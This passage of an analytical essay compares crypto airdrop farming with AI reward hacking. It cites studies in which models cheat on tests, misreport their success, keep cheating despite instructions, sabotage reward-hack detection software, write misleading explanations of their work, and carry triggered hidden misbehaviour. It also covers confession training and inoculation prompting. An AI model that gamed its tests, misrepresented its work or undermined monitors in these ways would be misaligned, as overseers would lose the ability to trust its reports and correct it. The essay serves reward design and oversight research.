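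cheema's complaint is that Anthropic barely estimated what difference this made. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the scenario as fiction and behave worse. The 43 percent figure doesn't distinguish between them. peralice's experiment is much smaller, but it measures the direction and size of the effect by running the same task with and without the cue.

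Wang and Huang propose estimating their λ from such comparisons, by observing an agent with and without evaluation. This is difficult when the agent can't tell which condition it is in, or when it can tell but the researcher thinks it can't. The problem was smaller for airdrops, because farmers who suspected a reward farmed more, and the drop in traffic after LayerZero's snapshot showed how much of that traffic had depended on the reward. A developer can look for a similar change between tests and ordinary use. Rogero cites a study of coding sessions with real users by the research organisation Transluce, which found that nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success or weakening oversight.

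### Confessing without a fine

LayerZero's amnesty let farmers keep 15 percent of their tokens if they confessed, so confessing paid only for those who thought their chance of detection was at least 85 percent. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a different incentive for AI models to confess. They trained GPT-5 Thinking to answer a request as usual and then, when asked, to write a separate account of whether it had followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. A judge scored this confession only for honesty, and the score did not affect the reward for the original answer.

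With this separation, the model loses nothing by confessing, as if LayerZero had let farmers confess and keep all their tokens. Suppose the model earns *A* for its answer whatever happens, and *h* for an honest confession. A false denial also earns *h* if it goes undetected, but earns nothing if the judge detects the lie, which happens with probability *p*. Confessing then earns *A* + *h*, while lying earns *A* + (1 − *p*)*h* on average, so confessing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

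The advantage disappears if the developer also punishes what the model confesses to. If the developer deducts a fraction *d* of *A* when the model confesses, confessing is better only when *ph* is greater than *dA*. With *A* equal to *h* and a deduction of 85 percent, the model should confess only if *p* is above 85 percent, the same threshold LayerZero's farmers faced.

LayerZero could not have let farmers who confessed keep their full reward, because its amnesty was meant to save tokens. A developer mainly wants the information, so it can let a model that cheats and confesses keep its full reward, but training then continues to strengthen the cheating. The developer therefore has to act on confessions, for example by repairing the test or discarding the answer before a user relies on it.

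In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that GPT-5 Thinking misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of all cases, including those where it behaved well. The share of misbehaviour it failed to confess therefore depends on how often it misbehaved, and would be less than a tenth if it misbehaved in half the cases but almost half if it misbehaved in 10 percent of them. OpenAI also found that training improved honesty only modestly, so much of that honesty was present before the training.

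A model can't confess to something it doesn't recognise as wrong. On some of METR's tasks, o3 reliably maintained that its cheating was what the user wanted. The judge also has to be able to detect lies. When peralice first looked at the runs in which Fable 5.2 had supposedly cheated, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be at fault. In fact, the numbers in Fable's explanations differed slightly from those in its code. Fable wrote these explanations as part of its ordinary work, not as confessions, but a judge that reads only the explanation could make the same mistake.

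A judge that accepts every admission without checking can also reward false confessions, since a model can earn full marks by admitting to something each time. LayerZero's vague definition might have led ordinary Merkly users to confess. An AI model would attach a warning to every piece of work, and users would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

### Giving permission to cheat

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behavior. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, mostly through invented documents, and then trained it on real coding environments that Anthropic had used in production. The model cheated, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software 12 percent of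 the time.

Standard safety training with chat-style questions made the model behave well in conversation but not in more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the training instructions presenting cheating as acceptable, was much simpler and worked better. The model still cheated in over 99 percent of attempts, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent.

One explanation is that a model trained to cheat against instructions learns more generally to ignore what people want. If the instructions permit cheating, the model is obeying when it cheats, so training does not strengthen disobedience. Rogero says that researchers still understand the effect poorly. The cheating was also partly planted, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training has these side effects.

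The timing of the instruction seems to matter a lot. METR tried several instructions on o3 after training, on a task where it cheated 80 percent of the time. It still cheated in 80 percent of runs when told not to cheat, in 70 percent when told not to reward hack, and in 95 percent when told to use only the methods the designer had probably intended. With only 20 runs per instruction, these differences could easily be chance, but none of the instructions solved the problem. Anthropic changed the instructions during training, when they could affect what its model learned from being rewarded.

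Tolerating token farmers is not really comparable to tolerating a model's cheating. Halaburda and colleagues defend only farmers who supply something useful. The cheating in Anthropic's study was worthless, and the developers tolerated it only to protect the model's behaviour elsewhere. There is also no evidence that calling farmers legitimate participants makes them more honest in other dealings. Tolerating the cheating doesn't reduce it, so a developer who wants working code must still fix the tests.

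Inoculation may also hide some of the damage. Rogero cites *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), which found that common remedies, including inoculation, can leave bad behaviour that appears only when something in the context triggers it. A test without the trigger would miss that behaviour.

### Copies, teams and budgets

When customers bring their own AI agents to a service, the cost of adding a participant (*k* in the splitting formula) falls close to the price of the computing needed to run another copy. Even a higher rate for the first few jobs then gives customers a reason to run many copies.

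Paying per task is safer only if the agent can't decide what counts as a task. If a company pays $10 for each software fault repaired, and the agent writes the fault reports, it can earn $50 by dividing one fault into five reports. Paying for the amount of verified work removes this gain, for the same reason that a proportional airdrop removed the gain from extra wallets.

Filters that look for similar behaviour will work badly on agents. Two strangers who use the same model may produce almost identical activity, as two people who followed the same tutorial did at Hop, and one owner can make copies behave differently by giving them different instructions. Similar activity is therefore better evidence of a shared model than of a shared owner, so a service that needs to count people must check who owns each agent.

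During training, it is difficult to divide the reward among the copies. Suppose 100 copies work as a team and share its reward equally. A copy whose work raises the team's score by 1 receives only 0.01, and the effects of the other 99 copies' work may easily drown out that signal. Rewarding each copy individually fixes this but gives it less reason to help the others.

Something like a shared pool already exists in a common way of training reasoning models. The developer runs a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose there are 16 attempts, honest work scores 0.8 and cheating scores 1:

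| Attempts that cheat | Group average | Advantage of each cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8125 | 0.1875 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 |

Each extra attempt that cheats reduces the gain for the others, as each extra wash trader did in LooksRare's pool. But traders had a reason to stop adding volume once the gain from wash trading vanished. When all 16 of the model's attempts cheat, none scores better than the others, so this part of the training neither strengthens nor weakens the habit, and the model keeps cheating.

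Experiments that measure how often capable language agents cheat under different ways of sharing rewards would be more useful here than the token record. The OpenAI incident shows that agents can coordinate through a channel nobody meant to give them, but not whether dividing the reward differently would have prevented it.

Habits can also pass from one model to the next. Rogero describes how OpenAI trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, using a reward that happened to favour mentions of goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then trained other models on its outputs, and they also kept mentioning goblins. Removing the first model would not have removed the habit from the later ones.

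Budgets do work on AI agents if they limit what agents can do and not just what they earn, but they must cover the whole group. A limit of $50 per agent lets 20 copies spend $1,000, much as Arbitrum's cap let one person collect 200 times the maximum award. The same applies to limits on computing time or on the number of files an agent may delete.

### A verdict on each lesson

The history of token reward farming is more useful for designing rewards than for changing a model's habits, because airdrops did not retrain the farmers. The verdicts below apply to agents capable enough to work out how they will be scored.

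| Lesson from token programs | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the rule before hunting for offenders | Carries over | A repaired test gives no reward for hidden cheating, though agents may look for another way in |
| Exclude or penalise whoever a filter catches | Carries over in part | Penalties can reduce cheating, but those on written reasoning can make it silent |
| Pay others to find cheating | Carries over in part | Monitors find real cases, but their rewards must also count false alarms |
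| Keep the criteria hidden | Carries over in part | Hidden tests help while agents can't reach them, training doesn't reveal them and models don't behave specially for them |
| Offer an amnesty | Carries over in part | A developer can make confession free, which a token project can't afford, but this doesn't discourage the offence |
| Tolerate farming that is useful | Does not carry over | Permission in training changes what a model learns, and the cheating it permits is worthless |
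| Don't pay per account | Carries over in part | It applies to outside agents and to spending limits, but in training the developer already controls the copies |
| Use a shared pool to limit losses | Does not carry over | A pool limits payments, while an agent can do damage that no payment measures |
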